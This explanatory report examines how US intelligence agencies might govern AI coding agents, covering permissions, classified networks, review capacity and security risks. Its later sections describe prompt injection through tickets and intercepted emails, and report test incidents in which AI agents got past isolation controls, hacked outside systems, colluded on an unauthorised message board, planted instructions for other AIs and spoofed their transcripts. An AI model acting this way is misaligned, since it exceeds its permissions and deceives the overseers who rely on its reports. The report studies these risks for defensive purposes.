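# Governing AI coding agents in US intelligence agencies before they are used at scale

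## What is an AI coding agent, and where would it work in an intelligence agency?

An AI coding agent is an AI system that carries out software tasks by itself. It reads files, runs commands, and proposes or makes changes to code. The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 organisations, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). They write and maintain their own software, some of it on classified networks, and are under presidential orders to adopt AI quickly. Coding agents are among the AI tools available. To govern coding agents, an agency has to decide what they may read and change, and who checks and is responsible for their work.

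An AI coding assistant is more limited than an agent because it only suggests code, and a person accepts or rejects the suggestion before anything happens. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with the NSA and four other government agencies, describes a generative model as producing text or images for a person to use. An agent connects such a model to other software so that it can plan and act without a person stepping in. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (January 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model combined with "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools. The model picks the next action, and the scaffolding carries it out or refuses it.

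On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" for artificial intelligence in official documents other than statutes. The Hindustan Times printed the order in full in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center is now the *Super Intelligence Security Center*. The NIST centre behind the January notice, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The order kept the existing legal definition of the technology for now and did not require anyone to rewrite older documents, so both terms are in use for the same technology.

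### One task, from request to proposed change

Suppose a program imports shipping records but drops every record whose date puts the day before the month. Two commercial products illustrate what happens when someone asks an agent to fix the program: Copilot cloud agent from GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts code, and Claude Code from the AI company Anthropic. The descriptions come mostly from the makers' documentation and cover ordinary commercial use.

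A developer describes the fault in a ticket and assigns the ticket to the agent. This step uses the right to start a session and the agent's right to read the ticket. A session can also start automatically. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, a customer can have the agent run on a schedule or in response to an event, such as a new ticket.

The agent then searches the code repository for the place where the program handles dates, which requires read access. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read and search files without asking permission. By default, it asks before editing a file or running a command that could alter the system.

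An assistant would stop about here, after suggesting a corrected line. The programmer would decide whether to use it, then run the tests and deal with whatever broke. The agent edits the files itself, so it needs write access. GitHub says its agent makes edits on a branch, a separate version of the code that leaves the main version untouched, and works in its own temporary development environment.

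The agent next runs the tests, which requires permission to execute commands. This permission is broad because a command can do nearly anything that the account running it can do. When a test fails, the agent can read the error, edit the code again and rerun the test without a new request.

Suppose the repair depends on a date-handling package that is not installed. To fetch it, the agent needs to run a command, reach a package registry over the network and write the result to disk. This step brings in outside code, and some packages run their own scripts during installation. Simple rules about commands are also unreliable here. Anthropic warns that a rule against a command matches its usual wording and can miss the same program in another form. For example, a rule that blocks "git push" does not catch "git -C . push". Restricting the agent's web-browsing tool to approved sites does not help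 either if the agent can still run a download program from the command line. Anthropic directs customers who need limits that hold regardless of wording to a sandbox, an isolated space where code can run without reaching other systems.

Last, the agent sends its branch to the shared code store and opens a pull request, which is a request for a person to merge the change into the main version. This requires write access to the agent's own branch but not the right to merge. When GitHub launched its Copilot agent, the agent could push only to a branch it had created, its access token covered a single code store, and the developer who had asked for the change could not approve it, according to TechTarget's *New GitHub Copilot agent edges into DevOps*. Once a colleague approves and merges the change, an automated pipeline builds, tests, scans and releases the code.

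An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "do not touch the login code", influences what the model tries to do, but not what the software allows. Anthropic makes this point about Claude Code, in which the program around the model checks each action against a set of rules. It applies the rules that deny an action first, then those that ask a person about it, then those that allow it, so a broad denial overrides any narrower permission. An agency that wants a limit to hold therefore has to enforce it in the software around the model, or in the network and accounts that software uses.

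### Where an agency builds its software

A development environment is the set of computers, code stores, tools and test systems in which people write software before it goes into use. Each developer or agent works in a workspace, a session with its own files and permissions. A commercial company may need only one environment, but an intelligence agency needs several because it keeps information of different sensitivity on separate networks.

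The lowest tier of network is unclassified. Above it are Secret networks, for information whose disclosure could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret networks, for information whose disclosure could cause exceptionally grave damage. Agencies also "air-gap" some networks, cutting them off from the outside entirely. Classified information is further divided into compartments, each open only to people approved for that subject. A programmer with a Top Secret clearance still cannot open a project in a compartment she has not been approved for.

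These divisions change how the agent would do the shipping records task. On an air-gapped network, the agent cannot call a model hosted on the internet, so the agency has to run the model on that network. The agent also cannot reach the public package registry, so it has to get the date package from a copy that someone has already brought in. Where two compartments have code stores on the same network, an agent that can read both could carry material from one to the other, though the same access would be harmless in a commercial firm. Contractors with clearances work beside government staff, so a single session may combine a government analyst's request, a contractor's code and another company's model.

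Few public accounts describe how this works day to day, and sellers write many of them. *Who Builds the Mission Now?*, a sponsored article by Bruhn in Intelligence Community News, describes workspaces that take two weeks or longer to set up because each needs approvals and configuration that only a handful of people understand. Bruhn's employer, Coder, sells a platform that creates workspaces from ready-made templates in minutes. He claims that one template works identically on an unclassified network, on a classified one and in an air-gapped facility. He reports no test of this, and it could hold only where an agency has already copied the models and packages the template needs onto each network.

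Before a system goes into use, it needs an authorization to operate (ATO), a senior official's formal acceptance of its security risk. The authorization covers what is inside a defined boundary. An agent added later that can run commands inside that boundary may pose a risk the official never considered.

Many of these systems are national security systems, meaning government computer systems that handle classified information or support military or intelligence missions, including those that contractors run for an agency. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Open Gov by Base's copy, 2026), uses the definition in federal law (44 U.S.C. 3552(b)(6)). It directs the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for these systems, to prioritize their cyber defence.

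### Analysts who build their own tools

Analysts, as well as professional programmers, now have a reason to open a workspace. Usually, an analyst who sees a gap in the agency's tools writes a requirement, officials turn it into a statement of work and then a contract, and a tool arrives months later. Bruhn argues that most of what the analyst understood is lost in this process. He sketches an alternative in which an analyst of open-source material picks a template, uses a coding assistant to build a prototype that is ready to test within days, and shares it within a week.

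The sketch is an illustration, not a reported case. The nearest real example he gives is Advana, a Defense Department data platform where analysts already build and share workflows without first setting up a formal program. Weatherford states in *Governing What You Cannot See*, another sponsored article from Coder, that the number of builders in the IC is already growing, but he gives no figure.

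Bruhn also relies on a study in *Science* which, as he reports it, found that experienced practitioners gained the most productivity from AI-assisted coding, and he counts the IC's senior analysts among such practitioners. But by his account the study compared them with junior developers, which suggests that the experience in question was in programming, and an analyst with twenty years on one target may have none. That analyst can judge very well whether a tool answers the intelligence question but may not be able to judge whether its code is safe. An agent widens this gap more than an assistant does, because its user is asked to approve commands as well as code.

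### Agent scale, and people in or on the loop

How much this matters depends on volume. Agent scale is the point at which agents make more changes than the existing staff can check one by one. As a ratio:

changes that agents make in a day ÷ changes that existing staff can check in a day

Agent scale begins when the ratio of changes agents make to changes reviewers can properly check passes 1. Suppose a group's reviewers can properly check 80 changes a day. Five agents that each make five changes a day produce 25, a ratio of about 0.3. Twenty such agents produce 100, a ratio of 1.25, so 20 changes a day either wait or go through unchecked.

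The number of agents needed to reach the threshold therefore varies. Long or difficult changes bring the threshold closer because each takes more time to check. Automation also brings it closer. Agents that start on a schedule add changes without adding requests, and some agents can create sub-agents to take on parts of a task, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors note. In an intelligence agency, a reviewer without access to a compartment cannot check the code inside it, so a small compartmented project could pass the threshold with three or four agents even if the agency as a whole had reviewers to spare.

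Two terms describe what people do on either side of that point. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action before it takes effect. With a human on the loop, a person sets limits, watches the system and can intervene, but does not approve each action. Official usage is a little looser. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended a human in the loop to "review, approve and monitor" what agents do, which includes some of the watching. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency lists the human-on-the-loop model, in which systems run autonomously, as one acceptable form of oversight.

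Commercial agents already offer both. Claude Code's Manual mode puts a person in the loop for edits and for commands that could modify the system. Anthropic explains that in auto mode, a second AI model reviews actions in the person's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. A person is then on the loop only if someone is watching, which the setting alone does not guarantee. Even in Manual mode, a developer who answers a prompt with "don't ask again" saves a rule that lets the same command run without approval in later sessions throughout that code store.

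Weatherford holds that the IC cannot have a person review every line of AI-generated code and should instead oversee agents through policy and boundaries. These would include tamper-proof logs of what each agent did, limits on the tools and code repositories it can reach, sandboxes for its code, and a feed of its activity into the agency's security monitoring. Coder sells much of this, which is a reason to look for other evidence that line-by-line review is impossible. An agency could also use different kinds of oversight within one task. It could let an agent edit and test freely inside a sandbox, with a person on the loop, and still require a named reviewer to approve the pull request. That reviewer's time would then set the lower half of the ratio.

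## How far have the agencies gone with coding agents?

In speeches and conference panels during 2026, officials from several US intelligence agencies mostly described AI for analysts, such as chatbots and drafting software. They often spoke of "agents" too, but usually meant programs that search intelligence data or hand work to one another, not programs that edit code. Most of the public evidence about coding assistants and coding agents comes from the Pentagon. Nine of the IC's 18 elements are part of the Pentagon, including the NSA, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which works with satellite images and maps, but the CIA is not.

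### The CIA

In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, 2026). The figure is hard to interpret because a project can be a small trial or a tool that thousands of people use, and Ellis did not say how many involved writing software.

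Ellis was more specific about analysts. In the coming years, the CIA plans to put AI "coworkers" into the platforms analysts use. These would draft key judgments, edit text, compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis, and flag trends for a person to review. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Coding agents could arrive well before that, because companies already sell them and programmers can catch some of their mistakes by running tests, while no test can show whether a judgment about a foreign leader's intentions is right.

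At the end of June, CIA Director John Ratcliffe described a reorganisation of the part of the agency where coding agents would probably run. According to FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI*, the Directorate of Digital Innovation became the Directorate of Mission Systems. It gave up offensive cyber operations and open-source intelligence, and now concentrates on cybersecurity, data and infrastructure. Ratcliffe wants the agency to give new tools to "every officer in every position". He also announced a "data sprint" to standardise data across the agency, which would make the data easier for any AI tool to use.

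The CIA is also buying technology faster. Ratcliffe said it had made nearly 400 acquisitions in the months since it launched a new purchasing framework, which aims to complete most commercial technology purchases within six months. A new Office of Corporate Partnerships gives companies a single point of contact and has already dealt with Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Dell. Amazon and Google both sell coding agents, but the 400 acquisitions cover all kinds of technology, and it is unclear from the total whether the CIA bought any coding agents. Ratcliffe also said the agency could not wait for a "risk-free approach" because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*).

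### The Defense Intelligence Agency

DIA already runs a generative AI chatbot, ChatDIA, on the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, a Top Secret network. Breaking Defense describes ChatDIA as the first such chatbot on that network. DIA introduced it on a small scale in autumn 2025 and expanded it that December. A coding agent on the network would also need a model running there, which DIA now has.

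On 12 August 2026, DIA's chief AI officer, Major General Robert Kinney, said the agency was in the middle of a 90-day "sprint" to build an AI platform for the whole organisation (DefenseScoop, 2026). On that schedule, the sprint would end by about 10 November. Kinney's team is also adopting the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. With MCP, an agency can build one connection to a database that any compatible AI program can use.

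DIA is updating ChatDIA to work with MCP and agents, and intends to pair agents with older datasets first, before giving them mission-specific tasks, according to ExecutiveGov. Kinney said that how agents should interact with one another still needs work. In GovCIO's *Agencies Accelerate AI Acquisition as Frontier Models Evolve*, he describes DIA as "laying the foundation and the pipes" for agents that it could build within the next year, which suggests DIA was not yet using them widely in August.

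All of this concerns access to intelligence data, but commercial coding agents can also use MCP, for example to read tickets, so DIA could later connect one to its own systems in the same way. It could probably buy one quickly too, because it has returned to using the other transaction agreement, a streamlined form of contract it had not used in years. Kinney told Breaking Defense that one purchase took 40 days from the first request for information to the award.

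### NGA, the NSA and the FBI

Michelle Aten, NGA's chief AI officer, wants agencies to share their agents across the IC so that each does not have to build the same one. She also wants continuous monitoring, with a human on the loop, so that staff can pull an agent "off the shelf" if it behaves strangely, repair it and put it back into use. She was describing what the agencies need, not a system already in operation. Even after a coding agent was withdrawn, the changes it had made would remain in the software until someone found and reversed them.

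NGA has a task force that measures the return on the agency's AI tools and looks for duplicates among them. Its work could eventually show whether coding tools save time at NGA, if the agency includes them in the review and publishes the results.

Less is public about the NSA. It planned to begin a reorganisation in October 2026 that would create a mission centre for AI and take full effect in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, which relies on a Nextgov/FCW report and an unnamed source. A new mission centre does not by itself show that an agency is using coding agents. The NSA is also exploring AI for triage, or sorting material so that people see the most important items first. The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11 ordered intelligence agencies to buy AI faster.

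The FBI, whose intelligence branch is part of the intelligence community, counts 139 AI use cases, and an internal board reviews the risk of each. Like the CIA's count of 300 projects, this total does not distinguish translation tools from agents that can edit code.

### The Pentagon's cancelled purchase

The clearest public plan to buy coding agents came from the Pentagon. On 19 February 2026, Army Contracting Command issued *AI-Enabled Software Development Coding Capabilities* (2026), a notice asking companies to propose coding tools for the Defense Department. It was acting for the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. Officials wrote that the department's developers lacked standard access to tools that are "commonplace in the commercial sector", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants AI-enabled coding tools for ‘tens of thousands’ of users*.

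The officials asked for coding assistants that work inside a programmer's editor and for agents that run from the command line and complete multistep tasks. They wanted the agents to work "with human oversight", according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Pushes Enterprise-Scale AI Coding Tools Across Defense Department* (2026). That phrase could mean that a person must approve the agents' actions (in the loop) or only monitors them and can intervene (on the loop).

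The tools had to serve tens of thousands of users, up to 100,000 according to a contract-tracking site's summary of the Army Contracting Command notice. Officials also wanted the tools to mark AI-generated code. Govly, another contract-tracking service, lists central administration and usage metrics among the requirements, which would have let the department measure how much its agents were doing.

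The notice required security approval at Impact Level 5, a Pentagon rating for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified information. It also asked for versions that could run on air-gapped networks. Level 5 approval alone would not have allowed an intelligence agency to put a tool on a Secret or Top Secret network, but the agency might have had a product designed to run there.

On 20 April, Army Contracting Command cancelled the entire request without giving a reason or awarding a contract. No successor appears to have followed. Parts of the department may still have bought coding agents since then. A single unit can use a different contract, and a purchase for a classified program may never appear in a public listing.

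The Pentagon still encourages its components to use AI to automate software development, most recently in an instruction that took effect on 8 September (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). The instruction requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. But there is still no public sign of the department-wide set of tools the Pentagon sought in February.

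### What Pentagon developers already do

Some military developers already use AI for coding. At the Air Force Sustainment Center, which maintains aircraft and their software, programmers work in pairs with an AI agent, according to GovCIO's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*. Kurt Jarvis, a technology chief there, said he had kept the same quality checks in his pipeline but ran them more often. People still review and approve the final product.

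The Naval Surface Warfare Center's Dahlgren Division, which develops weapons systems, hosts OpenAI models inside its own computing environment to keep code and weapons data off the public internet. Leroy Mrozowski, who leads software modernisation at the division, said its teams reject about 70% of AI-generated code before it reaches production. If that figure refers to whole changes of similar size, a team checks ten changes for every three it keeps. A unit with the same rejection rate would reach agent scale sooner than one would expect from the amount of software it finished, because its reviewers would spend most of their effort on code that nobody used.

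Neither organisation is part of the intelligence community, but their accounts are useful because they come from people who run software teams rather than from companies that sell the tools. They show that Pentagon developers are using AI-generated code, with people making the final decisions, but they do not show agents working unattended on large numbers of tasks.

Reported figures for agents in the Pentagon are larger. GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform, has 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Many people use the platform for office work. The department has since added ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration (ExecutiveGov, *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*). The Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces, runs nearly 200 agents autonomously (Konkel 2026, *‘Digital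 employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*). Neither total is a count of agents that edit code, so neither is evidence of how close the IC is to using coding agents at scale.

### Why commercial experience does not transfer directly

The February notice presented the commercial sector as the standard for the Pentagon to match. AI laboratories are the extreme case, because their engineers build the models, can try new ones before anyone else, and can run many copies at once on the company's own computers. Some technology companies measure their progress by the share of new code that AI writes, but that share does not measure agent scale. If a team's staff can still check every change, the team is below agent scale even when agents write nine-tenths of its code. A team that cannot check every change may be above it with agents writing only a tenth.

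An intelligence agency also faces delays that a laboratory does not, because it needs a model that officials have approved for the classified network and a supplier able to run it there. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Claude was until recently one of the few language models approved for the Pentagon's classified networks. It became available there through a 2024 deal with the software company Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which supplied the secure platforms.

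Approval can also end. In March 2026, the Pentagon was working to replace Anthropic's products after a dispute over limits on military use. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). A commercial developer can often switch models by changing a setting, but an agency that had built its agents around one supplier's model might have to find, install and approve another before work resumed.

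The choice of AI tools is now growing. In May, the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, to put their AI on its classified networks (Edwards, 2026, *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment*). The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the ratings for classified information. Their stated purposes are to help people understand situations, combine data and make decisions. They don't include software development, but several of the companies sell coding agents and may be able to offer them on the same networks.

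Even with an approved model, an air-gapped site can run only as many agents as its installed processors support, because it cannot rent extra capacity from a public cloud. This limit could keep the number of agents low for some time after an agency first allows them, though a small compartmented project could still reach agent scale.

### Has agent scale arrived?

The IC as a whole is probably not yet using coding agents at scale as of early October 2026. DIA was still preparing its systems for agents in August. The CIA's public plans centre on analysts, and the Pentagon cancelled its one known attempt to buy coding agents for its whole workforce. Weatherford, whose company sells software for managing coding agents and so has a reason to report heavy use, writes that discussion of AI-assisted development inside the IC has "moved fast" in recent months, but discussion is weaker evidence than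 actual use.

Outsiders cannot rule out that individual projects have passed the threshold. An agency could run coding agents on a classified network without telling anyone outside government, and officials who speak in public have little reason to discuss how their agencies build software. The lack of public examples is therefore much stronger evidence about the IC as a whole than about any one team.

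Agent scale could also come quickly. Several companies now have agreements to supply models to classified Pentagon networks, the CIA and DIA can buy technology in months or weeks, and the Pentagon encourages its developers to use AI. Once an agency has approved an agent for a network, adding more may require little more than licences and processors. Suppose an agency has 20,000 developers, each of whom can properly check four changes a day and has no other reviewers to call on. It would reach agent scale when the average developer gave agents more than four changes' worth of work a day. Buying tools for all of them would not be enough by itself, and an agency that already had the tools could reach that point without buying anything new, because its developers had grown used to handing over more tasks.

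To know whether its reviewers can keep up with its coding agents, an agency would have to count the changes the agents make and the changes its staff can properly check. The Pentagon's September instruction helps with part of the first count because, according to Harper, it requires software teams to record which AI models and versions they used to generate or test their software. Those records could show an agency where AI is writing code, but not whether its reviewers are keeping up.

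## What can go wrong when an agent works on an agency's code?

A backlog of unchecked changes matters only if some of the agent's work is bad. The agent may write insecure code, have broader permissions than its task requires, obey instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads, install a poisoned package or tool extension, or take actions nobody requested. Researchers have studied the security of AI-written code many times, mostly in public software and in tests. Evidence on the other four problems comes mainly from single incidents and disclosures by security researchers. No intelligence agency appears to have published its own figures.

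### Insecure code

A program can work correctly and still be unsafe. For example, a program that looks up a user in a database can keep the name the user typed separate from the database command, or paste the name straight into the command. Both versions find the right record, but the second lets an attacker type in a command of their own. Models learn from public code that contains both versions, and developers often ask for a feature without mentioning security.

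Veracode, which sells security scanning, gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models for its *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025). Each task left part of a function blank, and the model could fill the gap securely or insecurely. In 45% of cases the result contained the flaw being tested. The models usually chose the secure version for database queries and encryption. They did so less than 15% of the time for two flaws that a programmer can avoid only by knowing which data came from outside, which a single function does not show. Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) found little change, with an average pass rate of 56% and a high of 68% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Both reports tested models on their own, whereas an agent can read the rest of the project and run tests, so these results are a poor guide to the code an agent would produce.

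In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to write it again. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions, identical except that similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one and insecure in the other. They tested each finished program with an input known to trigger the original flaw. Across five agents, the share of secure results averaged 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to copy bugs narrowed the gap but did not close it.

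The study is small and has no human comparison, and programmers also copy the code around them. The finding still matters to an agency with a lot of old software, because an agent may reproduce old flaws in new places. Secure examples can also improve an agent's code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to build web applications next to secure examples, the share of results that were both correct and secure rose by an average of 4.4 percentage points compared with having no examples. An agency could therefore repair its old code before giving agents access to it. It could also have agents review the code they write. When the researchers had agents review their own flawed C and C++ code, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time.

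Agents do not always do worse than people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared pull requests from five commercial agents with human ones in public repositories. It searched the added code for patterns that often indicate a security weakness, such as a password written into the program. It found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones. The agents differed widely. Claude Code's rate was 9.5%, though its pull requests were about eight times larger than the others'. Within 90 days, maintainers had reversed 6.1% of the changes they accepted from OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% of those from Devin, another agent, and 11.5% of those from people. The data end in July 2025, and a search for patterns cannot confirm flaws or find subtle ones.

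*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examines agents' "silent" pull requests, which drew no discussion, and reports that 98.53% of them left the number of vulnerabilities in the project unchanged. That is reassuring about any single change, but at that rate, an agency that accepted 10,000 such changes would have about 147 that raised or lowered the number of vulnerabilities.

### Three figures in the intelligence debate

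Weatherford supports his warning to the IC with three statistics on AI-generated code. Only one of them closely matches its original source.

He cites 35 new vulnerabilities traced to AI-generated code in March 2026, up from 6 in January and 15 in February. The same counts appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. They come from *Vibe Security Radar*, a public tracker run by Georgia Tech's security lab, SSLab. The team starts with a published flaw that has a fix, traces the faulty lines back to the change that introduced them, and looks for a mark left by an AI tool, such as a co-author line. It then uses a language model to assess whether that change caused the flaw, as the tracker's methodology page explains.

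This method gives a minimum count, because many tools leave no mark and developers can delete the marks that other tools leave. Hanqing Zhao, one of the researchers, estimated in The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the real number is 5 to 10 times higher. The March count was probably also incomplete, because it appeared beside totals that ran only to 20 March.

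The counts cannot show whether AI-written code is more dangerous than human code. By 24 March, Georgia Tech SSLab had linked 78 of 46,831 published advisories to AI tools, or about one in 600. Zhao warns against reading that as a sign of safety because the team cannot tell whether AI wrote the code behind most of the others. The rise from 6 to 35 does not show that the code got worse either, since Claude Code accounted for 27 of the 35 and its use was growing quickly. The tracker also covers only publicly disclosed flaws with a public repair, so it would miss almost all flaws in an agency's own software.

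Weatherford next wrongly credits Veracode's 2025 report with finding 2.74 times more vulnerabilities in AI-generated code than in human code. Veracode did not test any human code. The number matches one in CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025), which found security issues "up to 2.74×" higher in AI pull requests. "Up to" suggests that this is the largest difference among several types of issue, not the average. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool, compared 320 pull requests that showed signs of AI authorship with 150 that did not. It acknowledges that some of the 150 may have involved AI too. The AI pull requests had about 1.7 times as many issues overall.

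The last figure is that AI-generated code creates 322% more privilege escalation paths, which are flaws that let a user gain rights they should not have. It comes from *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (Nussbaum, 2025), a post about code at Fortune 50 companies written for Apiiro, a security company that sells a product to find and fix these flaws. Nussbaum writes that such paths "jumped 322%" but gives no counts and does not say what he compared them with. IT Brew's *AI is fixing coding typos but creating timebombs* (2025) treats the figure as a comparison with code written without AI. Even if that is right, the increase may largely reflect the amount of code written. A rise of 322% means 4.2 times as many paths, and Nussbaum also reports that developers with AI made three to four times as many commits, or saved changes. If both figures compare the same groups over the same period, there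 were only 6% to 41% more paths per commit.

An agency should not use any of the three as an error rate for planning. It could get a more useful figure by testing the agents it intends to buy on copies of its own code.

### Permissions wider than the task

An agent repairing the program that imports shipping records needs only to edit one code repository and run its tests. If it works through the developer's own account, it can also reach every other repository, database and server the developer can access. These wide permissions increase the damage from a mistaken command, a hidden instruction or an action nobody asked for, and they could let the agent carry material from one compartment to another.

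The people who set an agent's permissions may choose sensible settings and still give it more access than they realize. Georgia Tech SSLab lists several flaws in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people connect to their messaging accounts. In one, if an administrator switched on a list of approved users but left it empty, it admitted everyone instead of no one. Another allowed files to be written outside the agent's sandbox.

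Passwords and access keys left in code widen permissions further, since anyone who reads the code can use them. The evidence conflicts on whether AI makes this more common. Nussbaum reports that developers with AI assistants exposed certain cloud keys nearly twice as often as their colleagues. Kraishan found signs of credentials in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Nussbaum studied large companies' code, while Kraishan studied popular public projects, where contributors know that strangers will read their work. An agency's private code is more like the code Nussbaum studied, but only Kraishan published his method.

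### Instructions hidden in what the agent reads

A language model receives both its task and the material it reads as text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts are instructions to follow. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions for the agent in a ticket, a code comment or a page of documentation, which is called prompt injection. If the attack works, the agent carries out those instructions with the permissions of the developer who started the session.

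Intelligence agencies are unusually exposed to planted instructions because they collect text that adversaries wrote. A developer building a tool to sort intercepted emails might give an agent a few hundred of them as test data. Any of the senders could have included an instruction for whatever AI system might read the email.

Agents can also be the attackers. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that some agents planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. An agency with many agents would therefore have to consider that one might misdirect another through a shared file or ticket.

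The tool around the model can also be vulnerable. Weatherford cites researchers at the security company Check Point, who disclosed flaws in a major AI coding tool in February 2026. Because of how the tool handled configuration files, an attacker's code could run as soon as a developer opened a compromised project. Even a model that resisted every hidden instruction would probably not have prevented this. Neither case shows how often prompt injection succeeds against current coding agents. That rate would vary with the model and with what the agent can do.

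### Poisoned packages and tool extensions

Most software projects include packages of other people's code. An attacker who publishes a harmful package, or takes over a trusted one, can get code into every project that installs it. Human developers install harmful packages too, but an agent may choose and install one in the middle of a task without anyone looking at its name.

Tool extensions carry a similar risk. An extension gives an agent a new ability, such as searching a database. It may contain code for the agent to run and text for the model to follow, and a malicious extension can attack through either. Weatherford cites more than 1,100 malicious packages in the collection of add-ons for OpenClaw, about one in five. His account is second-hand. OpenClaw's collection was also open to the public, so an agency that reviewed its own extensions should expect far fewer.

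AI tools may also increase the number of packages an agency has to check. Apiiro's *More Code = Wider Attack Surface* notes that coding assistants do not know which packages an organisation has approved. In its example, three developers each get a different suggestion for the same routine job, so the organisation has to maintain three packages instead of one. This is a vendor's illustration. An agency can reduce the problem by giving its agents the approved list and blocking all other packages.

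### Actions nobody instructed

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published practices for handling incidents caused by AI agents. The National Law Review explains that the agencies call an action "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. Prompt injection does not count, because the agent is then following an attacker's instructions.

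An agent can act in this way without anything like malice. It tries different ways to reach its goal, and when the expected one fails, it may use one that its operator never considered. This happened on a large scale at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

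METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which AI agents coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The apparent aim was to learn how the test's scoring software worked. Of the transcripts METR examined, 7% were spoofed, so an agency could not rely on an agent's own record of its work.

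METR took no payment, according to noze, but it worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI redacted parts of METR's report. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed some things when the reports came out.

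Later that month, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in its own tests. It ran 122 attempts at cybersecurity challenges with seven models. In 10 of them (about 8%), an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions failed and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to passages from its technical report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The activity lasted from 25 to 28 July, but AISI contained it within roughly an hour of discovering it, so detection seems to have taken much longer than containment.

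A second testing firm disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI, and the models sometimes compromised outside systems across the two sets of tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

These tests don't measure how often an agent would break into something during ordinary software work. The testers had asked the models to attack something and had weakened or removed the safeguards that customers normally get. An agent fixing a date format has much less reason to break into anything. But some agencies also write software for offensive cyber operations and may want models without those safeguards, so their conditions would be much closer to those in the tests.

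### What an air gap changes

An air gap doesn't fully remove any of the five failures, though it removes some of the ways in which they can cause harm.

Isolating a network protects least against insecure code. Fewer attackers can reach a flaw, but the agent is no less likely to write one, and slow patching may make it more likely to. Staff have to bring each security update across the gap, check it and install it, and the number of updates is rising quickly. According to Epoch AI (2026), major software makers and other notable organisations published about 2,500 high-severity and critical flaws in July 2026, roughly five times the monthly record before that April. A network that falls behind on updates keeps more flawed code. If that includes source code the agents can read, they have more bad examples to copy, which is the effect Sun and colleagues measured.

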